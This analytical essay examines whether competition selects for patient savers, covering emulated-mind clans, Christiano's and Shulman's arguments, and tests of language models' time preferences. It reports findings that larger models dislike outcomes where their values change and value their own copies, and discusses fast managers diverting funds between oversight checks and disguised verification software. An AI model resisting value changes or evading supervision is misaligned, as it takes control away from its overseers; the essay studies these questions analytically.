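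This explanation fits recent interest rates better than earlier rates. Global rates in the fourteenth century were around 11–12%, and a halving per generation would produce that only if a generation lasted about six years. Lenders could have been charging a large premium for risk, but then the halving explains only part of the rate. A commenter on Hanson's post objects that ageing matters more than sharing half one's genes, because people who expect to be old have less reason to save for themselves. Neither ageing nor shared genes applies directly to an institution, which doesn't age and doesn't need to leave its property to heirs. They matter only if the people in charge run the institution according to their own preferences.

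Hanson's second explanation is that people are bad at making long-term plans, so successful groups learned to distrust such plans and to avoid building up wealth that their members could steal. He points out that projects costing over a billion dollars make up 8% of global production and usually run late, exceed their budgets and cost more than they are worth. Instead of building up wealth, groups have invested in converting outsiders, raising children, gaining prestige and fighting wars, where bad managers find it harder to waste or steal the gains.

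The record of large projects supports his claim about planning, and the Taiwanese day traders show that people can keep making costly mistakes for years. But an institution that buys land and collects rent doesn't need to plan large projects or predict share prices. Theft and mismanagement are the stronger part of the explanation, since losing 2% a year would cancel the advantage in the example. They also explain why patient groups may have little wealth. A religion that spends its income teaching children gives up resources now to gain more followers later, but it would look impatient if judged only by its financial assets.

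Hanson favours the third explanation, that cultures are still learning how to make long-term investments. They have methods that work in a few areas, such as religious conversion, but no reliable general way to have people hold assets and carry out plans on the culture's behalf. In other areas, genes still determine how much people discount the future.

This explanation fits the uneven evidence best, but it is also the hardest to refute, because any failure to save can count as something cultures haven't learned yet. It would gain support if institutions that reinvest most of their income increased their share of wealth wherever the law protected them from theft and confiscation. That test would take a long time. An institution whose wealth had grown two percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's for the past 200 years would have increased its share about 55-fold. If it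 began with a millionth of the world's wealth, it would still own less than a hundredth of one per cent.

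## Judging the case of emulated minds

Selection among human institutions takes centuries, but software that thinks a thousand times faster than people would live through a century in about five weeks. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy run by emulated minds, or ems, hypothetical software copies of particular human brains that behave as the originals would. An em can earn wages, own property and make more copies of itself, so selection among ems could work through both copying and wealth.

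Hanson assumes that copying an em is cheap and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. Employers can copy trained workers, so competition between copies pushes wages down to within about four times the cost of the hardware they run on. All the copies of one person form a clan, and about 1,000 clans earn most of the wages. Ems can run at speeds from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, at a cost proportional to the speed, and a typical em runs about 1,000 times faster than a person. The economy doubles roughly every month, mainly because the number of ems grows. The era may last a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years.

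Nobody has built an em. Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived, which looks much less likely now than it did in 2016. But his scenario specifies wages, speeds and growth in enough detail to work out whom selection would favour.

### Who can save

An em that needs its whole wage to pay for hardware can't save, however patient it is. In the review *The Age of Em* (2016), Bayesian Investor asks whether Hanson's near-subsistence wages are 50% above subsistence or only 1%, and suspects that Hanson means 50%. An em could save up to a third of its wage in the first case, but only about 1% in the second.

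Suppose an em runs at 1,000 times human speed and works for what it experiences as a century. (In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimated that an em would have to retire after about that long.) It saves everything it earns above its running costs, and its savings double every calendar month, as the economy does. The table shows how much it has at the end and how fast it could then run forever on the return alone.

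| Wage relative to running costs | Savings, in subjective years of running costs | Speed the return can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 1% higher | 1.6 | 13 times human speed |
| 50% higher | 78 | 650 times human speed |
| Four times as high | 468 | 3,900 times human speed |

Even the poorest of these ems can afford to retire if it slows down, which fits Hanson's remark that slow retirement is very cheap. The savings are limited because, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains, a slower em needs less computing power but about the same amount of memory. Retirement also doesn't help an em under selection. If it spends its whole return on running, its wealth stays constant while the economy doubles every month, so its share of total wealth halves each month.

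Most ems would not work long enough to build up savings. According to MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, most are "spurs", copies that last a few hours before they end or retire. Anything a spur earns above its costs goes to whoever had it made, so the decision to save lies with the clan that supplies the copies or with the people and firms that own the hardware.

### Workers, clans and owners

Employers choose which workers to copy, and they have no reason to choose the ones that save most. A reviewer at Econlib (2016) asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy humble workaholics who have little personal life and are content to serve. If an employer owned such a worker and kept everything it earned, the worker could be copied a million times without ever having saved anything. Selection among workers would then favour productivity and low demands.

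Patience could still help a worker train for years or finish a dull task. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson includes "patient" in a long list of ways ems are likely to differ from us. However, an em may be patient with its work and have no interest in what happens after it retires, so we can infer little from this kind of selection about how the economy's wealth would be invested.

Clans are better candidates. Hanson expects them to act as units of finance, own large stakes in the firms where their members work, and pay for young members' training. A clan that spends less on its members' leisure can train more of them or buy more hardware, even if no single copy lives long enough to benefit. Its members also have almost all the same inherited traits, so the clan avoids most of the penalty for imperfect inheritance.

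Owners of capital don't need to work. In the scenario, humans can no longer earn wages but live comfortably on investments in the em economy. If humans own most of the hardware at the start, their saving matters more than that of the ems who do the work, at least until em clans accumulate their own property.

### Running speed and discounting

Two ems with the same attitude to the future will treat their savings very differently if one runs faster. The calculation below uses Hanson's monthly doubling and an assumed pure time preference of 2% per subjective year, compounded continuously.

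An em that runs at s times human speed lives through s subjective years in each calendar year, so its discount rate per calendar year is 0.02s. Wealth that doubles every month grows at a continuously compounded rate of 12 × ln 2, or about 8.32 per year. With logarithmic utility, the em consumes its wealth at a rate equal to its discount rate, as in the example of two savers. Its wealth therefore grows at the rate

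8.32 − 0.02s

per calendar year. This is zero when s is 8.32/0.02, or about 416. An em that runs faster than 416 times human speed runs down its wealth, even though its investments double every month.

| Speed relative to a human | Subjective time per month | Wealth after a month, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 200 |
| 100 | 8 years | 169 |
| 416 | 35 years | 100 |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 38 |

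The boom looks like slow growth to an em running at the typical speed, which earns a return of only 0.83% per subjective year. Its wealth grows only if its rate of pure time preference is lower than that. The threshold depends on how fast the economy grows. An em with a rate of 2% could run at up to 900 times human speed without losing wealth if the economy doubled every two weeks, but at only up to 2.3 times human speed if it doubled every 15 years, as the industrial economy has.

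The calculation leaves out wages, which would keep a fast em running after its savings were gone. It also depends on logarithmic utility. With growth this rapid, a small difference in the curvature of utility could outweigh a large difference in patience.

Selection through wealth would therefore favour slow owners over fast ones with the same psychology. Suppose two ems start with equal wealth and both discount at 2% per subjective year, but one runs at human speed and the other at the typical em speed. After a month, the slower one has more than five times as much wealth. A fast em could keep up only if it had an extremely low discount rate or cared about its clan's eventual size instead of its own consumption. An em that cared about clan size would have no pure time preference and would judge every investment by whether it doubled in a month, whatever its own speed.

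Speed also determines how quickly selection can separate patient clans from impatient ones. A one-point advantage takes 460 years to raise a share from 1% to half. For clans at 1,000 times human speed, those would be subjective years and would pass in five and a half calendar months, well within the era that Hanson describes.

Differences in patience between human owners would hardly matter over two years. Owners with a discount rate of 2% a year would lose only about 4% of their share of the wealth by consuming. Hanson expects the human share to fall even though total human wealth rises fast, so the fall would need another cause. A slightly lower return on human investments would be enough. If the economy doubled every 30 days but human investments doubled every 35, the human share would shrink by more than 90% in two years.

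### Slow owners and fast managers

A clan could benefit from the effect of speed by letting its slower members decide how to invest. In *Long Views Are Coming*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that slower ems could control long-term choices because they would naturally have longer views. The calculation supports him. An em that runs at human speed and has a discount rate of 2% per subjective year gives a benefit one calendar year away 98% of its full weight. At 1,000 times human speed, the same benefit is a thousand subjective years away and has practically no weight.

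But slow owners would struggle to supervise anyone. Hanson expects managers to run faster than other workers so that they can coordinate more tasks. If an owner running at human speed checked the accounts once a month, a manager running 1,000 times as fast would have 83 subjective years between inspections. The manager could use that time to divert money to itself or take the firm in a direction the owner didn't want. Clan members might trust one another enough to make this arrangement work. The owner could also employ fast auditors, but they would need watching too.

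Slow ems also face a greater risk of disaster per year they experience. A 10% risk per calendar year that the em civilisation collapses is a 10% risk per subjective year for an em at human speed, but only 0.01% for one that runs 1,000 times faster. Hanson notes that slow retirees' lifespans depend mainly on the civilisation's stability. He thinks the institutions that keep the peace among powerful ems could also protect weak ones from theft. If he is wrong, slow owners would lose their savings to faster rivals and gain nothing from their patience.

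### Wanting to plan and being able to

Hanson's suggestion about slow ems is part of a wider claim that competition will eventually produce agents that care about the distant future and can plan for it. He calls the moment when such agents dominate "Long View Day" and considers it one of the most important dates in the future.

He first has to explain why billions of years of competition haven't already produced them. His answer, as in his puzzle about long-lived institutions, is that long plans are much harder to make than short ones. Predators evolved to plan over part of a chase, and human foragers didn't plan much further ahead. Farmers learned to save grain for the winter and for spring planting only after much cultural selection. Organisations today reliably manage only modest plans for a few years.

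Selection may not reward patience until planning has improved. Suppose that a patient agent can earn 5% a year from short projects, or put everything into a 50-year project that returns 7% a year if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Over 50 years, the short projects multiply its money by 11.5 and a successful long project multiplies it by 29.5, so the long project has the higher expected return only if it succeeds at least 39% of the time. Below that rate, agents that commit to long projects will on average fall behind those that don't, however much they care about the result.

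Hanson thinks long plans are so unreliable partly because planners have poor incentives. Someone whose five-year plan fails may lose their career, while someone with a 50-year plan can retire before anyone finds out it was wrong. He proposes experiments with long-term prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and so have a reason to forecast them accurately. He also warns against simply adopting plans that advocates now claim will help in the long run, since the low quality of such plans is part of the problem.

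Ems might learn faster because they would see more plans finish. A typical clan could complete 40 successive plans of 50 subjective years each within two calendar years. This would help with software, training and management, but not much with plans that depend on slow physical processes, since a bridge or a mine would still age at its usual rate.

Hanson describes the contest as a "race to the top", because any family, firm or nation gains by learning to plan further ahead, without waiting for others to do the same. This seems right for an organisation's own investments. It is less convincing for shared problems such as the risk of war, where a far-sighted group gives something up by showing restraint and its rivals share the benefit. Hanson accepts that far-sighted groups could still fight over which direction the future should take, or fail to coordinate.

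### Does selection prefer selfish agents?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi discusses how groups with uncompetitive values might compete hard for a while and pursue those values once they are safe. He traces the idea to Carl Shulman in 2012 and to Paul Christiano, who elaborated on it in 2013. Christiano makes the most direct argument that selection favours patience.

Any goal can spread if it leads an agent to invest, and Christiano argues that caring about the distant future gives agents with very different goals the same reason to invest. Whether a clan wants to relieve suffering or to fill the universe with its own copies, it must first acquire resources and protect them, or its rivals will take everything. On this view, competition favours patient agents whatever their ultimate goals.

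Christiano offers two reasons why evolution hasn't worked this way so far. Animals don't work backwards from a distant goal to the steps that would achieve it, so the animals that gather resources are mostly those with a direct urge to do so. Parents also can't reliably pass on their values, because each generation starts with a new set. Human organisations have the same problem. A foundation, for example, has to hire its staff from the general population and gradually comes to share their values. Minds that plan well and copy themselves accurately would remove both obstacles. The second reason resembles Hanson's 1997 case for patient asexual descendants.

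Christiano's conclusion is hopeful. Most selfish desires concern the near future, so he expects them to lose influence to people's wishes for the distant future, which are closer to their moral views.

### Testing the argument's premises

The claim that selection doesn't depend on agents' goals holds only while agents put off acting on them. A clan that gives away 1% of its wealth per subjective year to relieve suffering grows one percentage point more slowly than a clan that reinvests everything. If the two start with equal wealth, the generous clan's share of their combined wealth falls to 1% after 460 subjective years. To keep up, it would have to save everything and help nobody until the competition ended. People who can't bear to wait while others suffer are impatient in this sense, and selection would work against them as surely as it would against people who spend on themselves.

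The link between selfishness and impatience is also weaker for ems than for people. A person has little selfish reason to care about the year 3000, but an em could still be running then. Hanson expects that ems could live as long as their civilisation lasts, although they would have to retire after a few subjective centuries, when their minds became inflexible. An entirely selfish em could therefore save for its own distant future as patiently as a philanthropist.

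Patient agents may also want terrible things. Religious and political fanatics often care a great deal about the distant future, and they may recruit faster than moderate groups, especially in a crisis. Suppose a benevolent patient group starts with 10% of all wealth and grows 1.5 percentage points a year faster than the impatient majority, while a fanatical group starts with 0.1% and grows two points faster than the majority. The fanatics overtake the benevolent group after about 920 years because they grow half a point faster. After 395 years, however, the benevolent group would hold about 91% of the wealth, and selection for patience would seem to have favored good values.

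Nobody can estimate such growth rates well over centuries, so the example doesn't show that fanatics would win. They might provoke opposition or make bad investments, while moderate groups might cooperate better and keep more accurate beliefs. But patience alone doesn't favour the benevolent group, so Christiano's conclusion needs another reason to expect good values to spread at least as fast as bad ones.

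Another doubt is whether those who care most about the future would have the most influence over it. They may hesitate to take drastic, irreversible steps because they know how much could go wrong and are unsure whether they would still endorse their present values after more thought. Meanwhile, a ruler who cares only about the next election can change institutions for centuries without intending to. This objection applies most strongly to single decisions with lasting effects, and less to the gradual growth of savings, which requires no drastic action.

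Hanson doubts that selection would stay neutral between goals. In his Overcoming Bias post *On Evolved Values*, he predicts that our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will come to value having more descendants for its own sake. In 1997 he thought this goal was too abstract for life to have encoded so far, but an agent that understood and wanted it directly would choose better in a new environment.

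Christiano's philanthropist can also understand what selection rewards and pursue it as a means to something else. It behaves the same as a pure replicator if it reasons perfectly and never spends early. If occasional mistakes lose it 0.1% of its growth per subjective year, the pure replicator would still need 4,600 subjective years to go from 1% of the wealth to half. At the typical em speed, that is 4.6 calendar years, which is longer than Hanson expects the em era to last. Hanson's prediction may therefore hold only for very long competitions.

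### Clans that reset their members

All of these arguments depend on goals lasting. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a group of related ems could preserve its goals. The members of this group, which Shulman calls a "superorganism", are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. The group saves a copy of an em whose loyalties it has tested thoroughly, and runs new copies from that saved state. Each copy agrees to be deleted after a limited time, before its experiences can change its values.

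The method prevents small changes from accumulating. In the earlier example of weekly succession with 99% fidelity, a line has only a 59% chance of still being disposed to save after a year. If the clan instead deletes every copy after a week and starts again from the same saved state, 99% of its copies have the disposition at the end of any week, however many years have passed.

The copies also forget what they learned that week. A clan that wants to use new knowledge must periodically save new states, and each new state could bring a change in values. If it updates the saved state four times a year, with a 1% risk each time, it has a 96% chance of keeping the disposition for a year. This is much better than weekly succession, but the whole clan would share any fault in the saved state, so it would need to test each update very carefully.

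Resetting would also raise productivity. Human performance varies widely with tiredness and boredom. A clan could save an em at its best moment and use a fresh copy for every short task, which Shulman thinks might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. It could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the ones that did best and delete the rest. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let a clan outbid others for computers. Ems that valued their own survival and depended on wages could then no longer afford the hardware they need to run.

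This could separate patience from self-interest in a way that Christiano's argument doesn't require. A member of such a clan gives up its whole future to benefit other copies. It would look extremely impatient judged only by its own prospects, but the clan as a whole may be investing for the very long term.

The same clans could also profit by copying themselves less. Suppose that a clan has developed an improved em that costs one credit an hour to run. Because its copies compete for the same customers, each earns 2 − n/1,000 credits an hour when n of them are working. If the clan adds copies until another would bring no gain, it has 1,000 and makes no profit. If it stops at 500, each earns 1.5 credits an hour, and the clan has 250 credits an hour left after running costs to spend on research or hardware. Shulman argues that shared, stable values would let a clan limit its copying in this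 way without relying on patents or courts. Selection by number of copies would favour running 1,000 for now, but selection by wealth would favour stopping at 500, which could also pay for more copies later.

A patient clan of this kind need not be peaceful. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Selfish individuals would see a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism might see only a temporary loss of copies. If its population could double every month, it would recover in a little over three months, a delay that would hardly matter to a clan that cared mainly about its position in ten years.

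### What could stop the competition

Assadi asks whether competition will decide the future at all. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. He says any of three conditions could in principle prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between many separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

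If competition must decide the outcome when none of the three exists, then the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who gives each factor a probability of 70% should put the result at 34% or more. To bring this minimum below 1%, they would have to be more than 78% confident that each condition holds, given that the earlier ones had failed. A 10% chance that humanity first goes extinct or loses control to AI would lower the 34% to 31%. The formula gives only a minimum because a condition may hold without preventing the outcome. For example, a world government might choose not to restrain competition, or it might collapse after a million years and leave most of the future to its competing successors.

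A world government could end patient savers' advantage by taxing wealth or limiting copying, but if it only protected property, their share of wealth would keep growing. Hanson argues that selection would continue under a government, since it would favour those best at winning the government's support. He thinks the only way to escape selection is to slow change almost to a stop, which would need a strong government over the whole civilisation. He considers the risk too great, because a society that stopped changing might slowly decay.

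Coordination might be easier for ems than for people. Shulman suggests that rival clans could enforce a treaty with inspection teams that include members of every clan. If the teams were regularly reset to earlier saved states, they would forget any secrets they had seen, so each side could safely let them in. Assadi is more cautious about whether advanced software will cooperate easily, since systems that resemble today's machine learning might understand their own code little better than we understand our brains. He also describes a 2015 contest to write software for checking that a country had dismantled its nuclear weapons. The winning program looked innocent but could be made to accept objects with very little nuclear material as real weapons. Rivals who build an inspection system together would have to rule out such tricks.

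A strong defence would remove the need for agreement. Some hunter-gatherers kept their way of life on remote islands because farmers couldn't yet reach them by ship. Far in the future, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another. A group that had secured its territory in a similar way could stop competing and use its resources as it liked. Assadi points out that people may first have to give up present consumption for benefits in the far future, and he doubts we can count on them to do so.

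Patience would therefore help a clan become safe, but after that the clan could consume freely without losing what it held. An impatient clan that happened to own defensible territory at the time would also be safe. Selection would no longer take that territory away, and the division of resources at that moment could last indefinitely.

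## Judging the case of present AI agents

Ems could own property and order their own copies, but few AI agents in use today can do either. A developer trains a model and starts more copies of it when customers pay for them. The earnings go to the developer or the customer, so an agent's wealth does not depend on whether it saves carefully or wastes its budget. Selection for patience therefore barely operates on the agents themselves, through either copies or wealth.

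AI agents spread when developers and customers choose them. Suppose a job costs $20 with one coding model and $30 with another, but the second model's code needs $15 less in repairs six months later. The second model saves $5 overall, but only a customer who counts the repairs will pick it for that reason. Competition between models can therefore reward work with later benefits, but only if buyers receive those benefits and look far enough ahead to count them. A model that set aside computing time for its own successors would cost more to run and would probably lose customers.

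Developers also control inheritance, because they decide which version of a model to build on and how to train its successor. Whether a disposition to save survives depends on those decisions.

### How training sets a horizon

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. The usual aim is to maximise the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor, γ, for each step of delay, as in Samuelson's model. The developer chooses γ. If it is zero, only the immediate reward counts. If it is 0.99, a reward 69 steps later counts half as much as one now. That delay is just over a minute if each step takes a second, and nearly ten weeks if each step takes a day.

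Training is often divided into episodes, and rewards that arrive after an episode ends don't count, even if the discount factor γ is one. Suppose an agent can spend an hour building a tool that saves ten minutes on every later task. If only three tasks remain in the episode, building the tool wastes half an hour overall, so training discourages it, but if 12 remain, it saves an hour overall and training encourages it.

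We can't infer from either setting what an agent will do outside training. A developer may choose a low γ only because distant rewards make learning noisier. A language model whose training tasks all lasted an hour or less may still follow an instruction to invest for ten years, because it has learned about investment from human writing.

### Short-sighted learners that invested

Selection between learners can also favour behaviour whose benefits arrive after the horizon each learner is trained on. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with a simple game in which a learner repeatedly plays against its own previous move. The table gives the learner's reward at each step.

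| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Cooperating always lowers an agent's reward by half a unit now and raises it by one unit at the next step, so an agent with a discount factor above 0.5 should cooperate. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so their learners should have defected every time.

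Learners that trained alone almost always defected. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the weakest 20% with copies of the strongest 20%. Many of these populations cooperated, especially if they were large and replacements were frequent. A learner that keeps cooperating earns zero per step, while one that keeps defecting loses half a unit per step. Each learner's own training still pushed it towards defection, but the copying favoured learners that had cooperated.

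The effect nearly disappeared when Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the game at every step. The reward for cooperating then went to whichever learner arrived next, so cooperation raised a rival's score. Programs that share a pool of credits face the same problem. Cooperation still reached as much as 20% in small populations with very frequent replacement.

Even without selection between learners, a learner can also behave as if it cared about the future. In another test, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning, in which a learner estimates the reward that follows each action. With γ, the weight on future reward, set to zero, three of five runs still settled at 80–90% cooperation. The learner had mostly cooperated right after earlier cooperation, when rewards were higher, so it estimated about the same reward for cooperating as for defecting.

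Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose users become more interested in the kinds of article they see, and use the service more when they like the articles and less when they don't. Population-based training made the recommendation programs accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Moving the programs between copies of the environment did not work well in this simulation.

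The learners were tiny. In the cooperation game, each had only one adjustable number, and the researchers had deliberately built in the delayed reward. The experiment shows that selection can favour investment among learners trained to ignore the future, but not how strong this effect is for language models. Developers select in a similar way when they train several versions of a model and keep the best. If they judge the versions partly by whether users return the next month, they may favour behaviour whose benefits come long after any training episode ends.

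### What language models answer about waiting

Researchers have begun to give language models the kinds of questions that economists use to measure people's impatience. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to compare 20 cents in four weeks with a payment in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13 over eight questions. Each model had to give the number of the first question at which it would wait for the 20 cents.

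The questions are too coarse to distinguish levels of patience that would matter for selection. A model that would rather have 20 cents in four weeks than 19 in one week might have a discount rate anywhere between zero and about 143% a year. Savers with discount rates of 1% and 100% a year would give the same answer, but if both were in the same market, the first would soon own nearly everything.

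Mazyaki and colleagues also changed the prompt, such as by telling the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented, to act as a finance minister, or to imagine living through a disaster. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini responded strongly and in the right direction to the instructions about time. Both became more patient as finance ministers and less patient in a disaster. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while a small Llama model's answers were scattered. Telling a model that it lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made no clear difference. The abstract mentions a comparison with people, but the paper gives no figures for them.

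A DeepSeek model first chose to wait at question 5 on one occasion and at question 7 on another. Starting to wait at question 5 implies a discount rate of at most about 4,700% a year, while starting at question 7 implies at least 14,500%. When asked to explain its choices, the model wrote that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated a typical human answer. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the unstable answers.

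Larger sums and longer delays give a more useful range. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. The researchers found the later amounts that each model valued as much as the immediate $1,000 and used them to draw its discount curve. GPT-4o's curve was close to hyperbolic, and hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The main analysis left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so it does not show how common consistent preferences are.

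The researchers conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but a hyperbolic discount curve alone does not show this, because the curve's steepness also matters. At a hyperbolic rate of one per month, a benefit five years away keeps only 1.6% of its value, compared with 55% at a constant rate of about 1% a month. Noisy forecasts can also produce a hyperbolic curve without any impatience.

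*Utility Engineering* also examined how models value copies. It scored imagined outcomes by how many AIs would be copied and how similar they would be to the model, then compared these scores with the model's preferences. The correlation was moderate, and above 50% for some models. Larger models also tended to dislike outcomes in which their values changed. An agent with such preferences might try to preserve its disposition to save, if it had one. But these were answers about hypothetical outcomes, and developers decide what gets copied.

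*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people using a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than people's. On the hyperbolic curve that the questionnaire assumes, a payment a year away keeps about 17% of its value for people and between 39% and 63% for the models. The models were therefore more patient than people, but their discount rates were still far above the near-zero rate favoured among exact copies in a safe, stationary population. When asked to reason step by step, a small model became less patient and a somewhat larger one became more patient.

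The same researchers tested whether models could take a deadline into account. Each of 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the money was needed within one to five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. The Claude models and several other leading systems made the right choice 95–100% of the time, although the smaller Claude models seemed to use a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

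An agent that waited ten years for money it needed in two would look extraordinarily patient to an observer who did not know about the deadline. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found a similar problem in interpreting models' choices when it varied the length of a delay and the extra payment for waiting. For most models, including several that reason before answering, willingness to wait did not change consistently with the delay and the payment, so a discount rate calculated from their answers would mean little.

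Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also change Qwen3-4B's apparent patience by altering its internal activity while it produced an answer. The strongest useful setting multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, and stronger settings made the writing worse. An operator with access to a model's internals might therefore be able to adjust its patience without retraining, which makes a preference even less likely to last long enough for selection to act on it.

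None of these tests gave a model money it could keep or spend. The Danish study described earlier linked people's choices about real payments to their wealth, and no comparable evidence exists for language models. A model's answers may predict what it would advise a user to do, or how it would answer a similar question, but it is unknown whether they predict how an agent would manage its own savings.

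### Finishing long tasks

An agent may be able to complete a long task without caring what happens afterwards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

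Time horizon measures ability, not time preference. An agent that completes a 16-hour job may give no weight to what happens in the 17th hour, while one that fails at most tasks longer than ten minutes may want to benefit people a century from now. A longer time horizon therefore doesn't show that a model's discount rate has fallen.

Ability still matters because patience is an advantage only if long projects succeed often enough, as with Hanson's long plans. Suppose a project has five 16-hour stages and fails if any stage fails. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each stage would finish only 3% of such projects, while one with a 95% chance would finish 77%.

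### Testing competition in a simulation

A direct test would put language-model agents in a simulated market where they keep their earnings from round to round and decide how much to reinvest. Researchers could then check whether the agents that ended up rich had saved more, made better investments or just been lucky. Telling half the agents to save 99% of their wealth each round and the other half 97% would be less informative, because it would mostly confirm the arithmetic of the two savers.

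The test would need many rounds or many repetitions. Suppose one agent's wealth grows 2% faster per round than another's, and chance adds a difference between them each round with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. After 50 rounds, the faster-growing agent has only about a 76% chance of being ahead. Across ten such pairs, the faster-growing agents would have about a 99% chance of being ahead on average. The agents also shouldn't know which round is the last, since a patient agent has no reason to keep investing if its savings will disappear when the simulation ends.

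The researchers could test selection through copying by regularly replacing the poorest agents with copies of the richest, as in population-based training. If all the agents used the same model with different instructions, selection would act only on the instructions. A result that favoured saving would then show which instructions succeed in that market, not what the model itself prefers.

### Who would save after full automation

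AI could also make patience more valuable for the people who own it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) ask who would own the world's wealth once machines could do all work. They don't predict when that will happen.

At present, they argue, capital needs workers to operate it. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich build up more capital, its return falls and wages rise. This limits how far savers can pull ahead in income. If robots can use the hammers, extra capital remains productive, and almost all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. Impatient households in Becker's model could at least live on their wages, but full automation would remove that protection.

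Higher returns can make differences in saving widen wealth gaps faster. Suppose one owner reinvests 90% of its income and another 80%. With a return of 5% a year, the first owner's wealth takes about 145 years to double relative to the second's. With a return of 30%, it takes 29 years. But if each owner consumes a fixed share of its wealth, as the two logarithmic savers did, the return cancels out, so a higher return does not speed up selection. Whether automation would speed up selection therefore depends on how owners respond to higher returns.

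Trammell and Patel do not expect patience to be enough. They predict that most wealth would end up with those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can commit themselves and their heirs to the same strategy. The right amount is close to what the Kelly rule prescribes, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Differences in forecasting skill would matter less, because everyone with the same budget could buy equally good advice from AI. Impatient investors would therefore lose one way of beating patient ones.

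Starting wealth matters partly because large investors can earn higher returns. Many fast-growing firms are private and closed to small savers, and the share of US corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A large investor that consumes 3% of its wealth each year and earns 31% on the rest would grow its wealth slightly faster than a more patient small investor that consumes 1% and earns 28%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and patience would not help them if their wages disappeared before they had saved anything.

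Heirs are another risk. If one generation of a family spends half its fortune, the family never regains its share against an equally patient rival. Trammell and Patel therefore expect owners to invest in ways of binding their heirs, and they note that AI agents may be much easier to commit to a policy than people are. An AI trustee could follow an instruction to reinvest for centuries without any time preference of its own. Selection would then favour owners who gave that instruction.

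Governments could interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel recommend taxing large fortunes at higher rates, but warn that owners could move their capital to countries with lower taxes, so a tax would need international cooperation. Governments could also require the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth. US foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, which would hardly slow the growth of a foundation that earned 30%. If governments permanently limited inequality, the advantage could pass from people who save the most to those who have the most children, so selection would depend on reproduction again.

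### Would machines own the capital?

The argument depends on labour losing its value. In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, the economist Alex Imas suggests that people may keep paying for services they want from other people, such as a performance by a human dancer. Patel objects that people would also buy goods made by machines, while machines would not buy human services in return, so the human part of the economy could keep shrinking. Imas replies that economists lack the data about demand that they need to make confident forecasts.

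Recent evidence does not settle the matter either. Krugman (2026) writes in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that workers' share of US income was falling rapidly even before the AI boom, and he expects AI to speed up the decline. But Imas points to research that finds no fall once accounting methods are held constant.

The blogger thezvi raises a different objection in *Dos Capital*, arguing that the conclusion depends on humans keeping their capital and on others continuing to respect their property. If AIs could own capital, they would eventually have most of it. Selection would then act directly on the AIs' own saving, which it barely does today.

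Some people are considering ways to give AIs property. In *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) and Assadi discuss why people might do so and whether it would encourage AIs to act as humans intend. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes paying AIs for their work and creating institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. He also proposes training AIs to be very averse to risk.

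Strong aversion to risk could cost such AIs most of their share of wealth, however patient they were. In the earlier example of a risky and a safe asset, an investor who follows the Kelly rule puts everything into the risky one and gains two percentage points a year over the safe one. An AI with a curvature of 10 puts only a tenth of its wealth into the risky asset and gains about 0.4 points. If the two consume the same share of their wealth, the AI's wealth relative to the other investor's halves about every 43 years. To keep up, the AI would have to reduce its yearly consumption by about 1.6% of its wealth.

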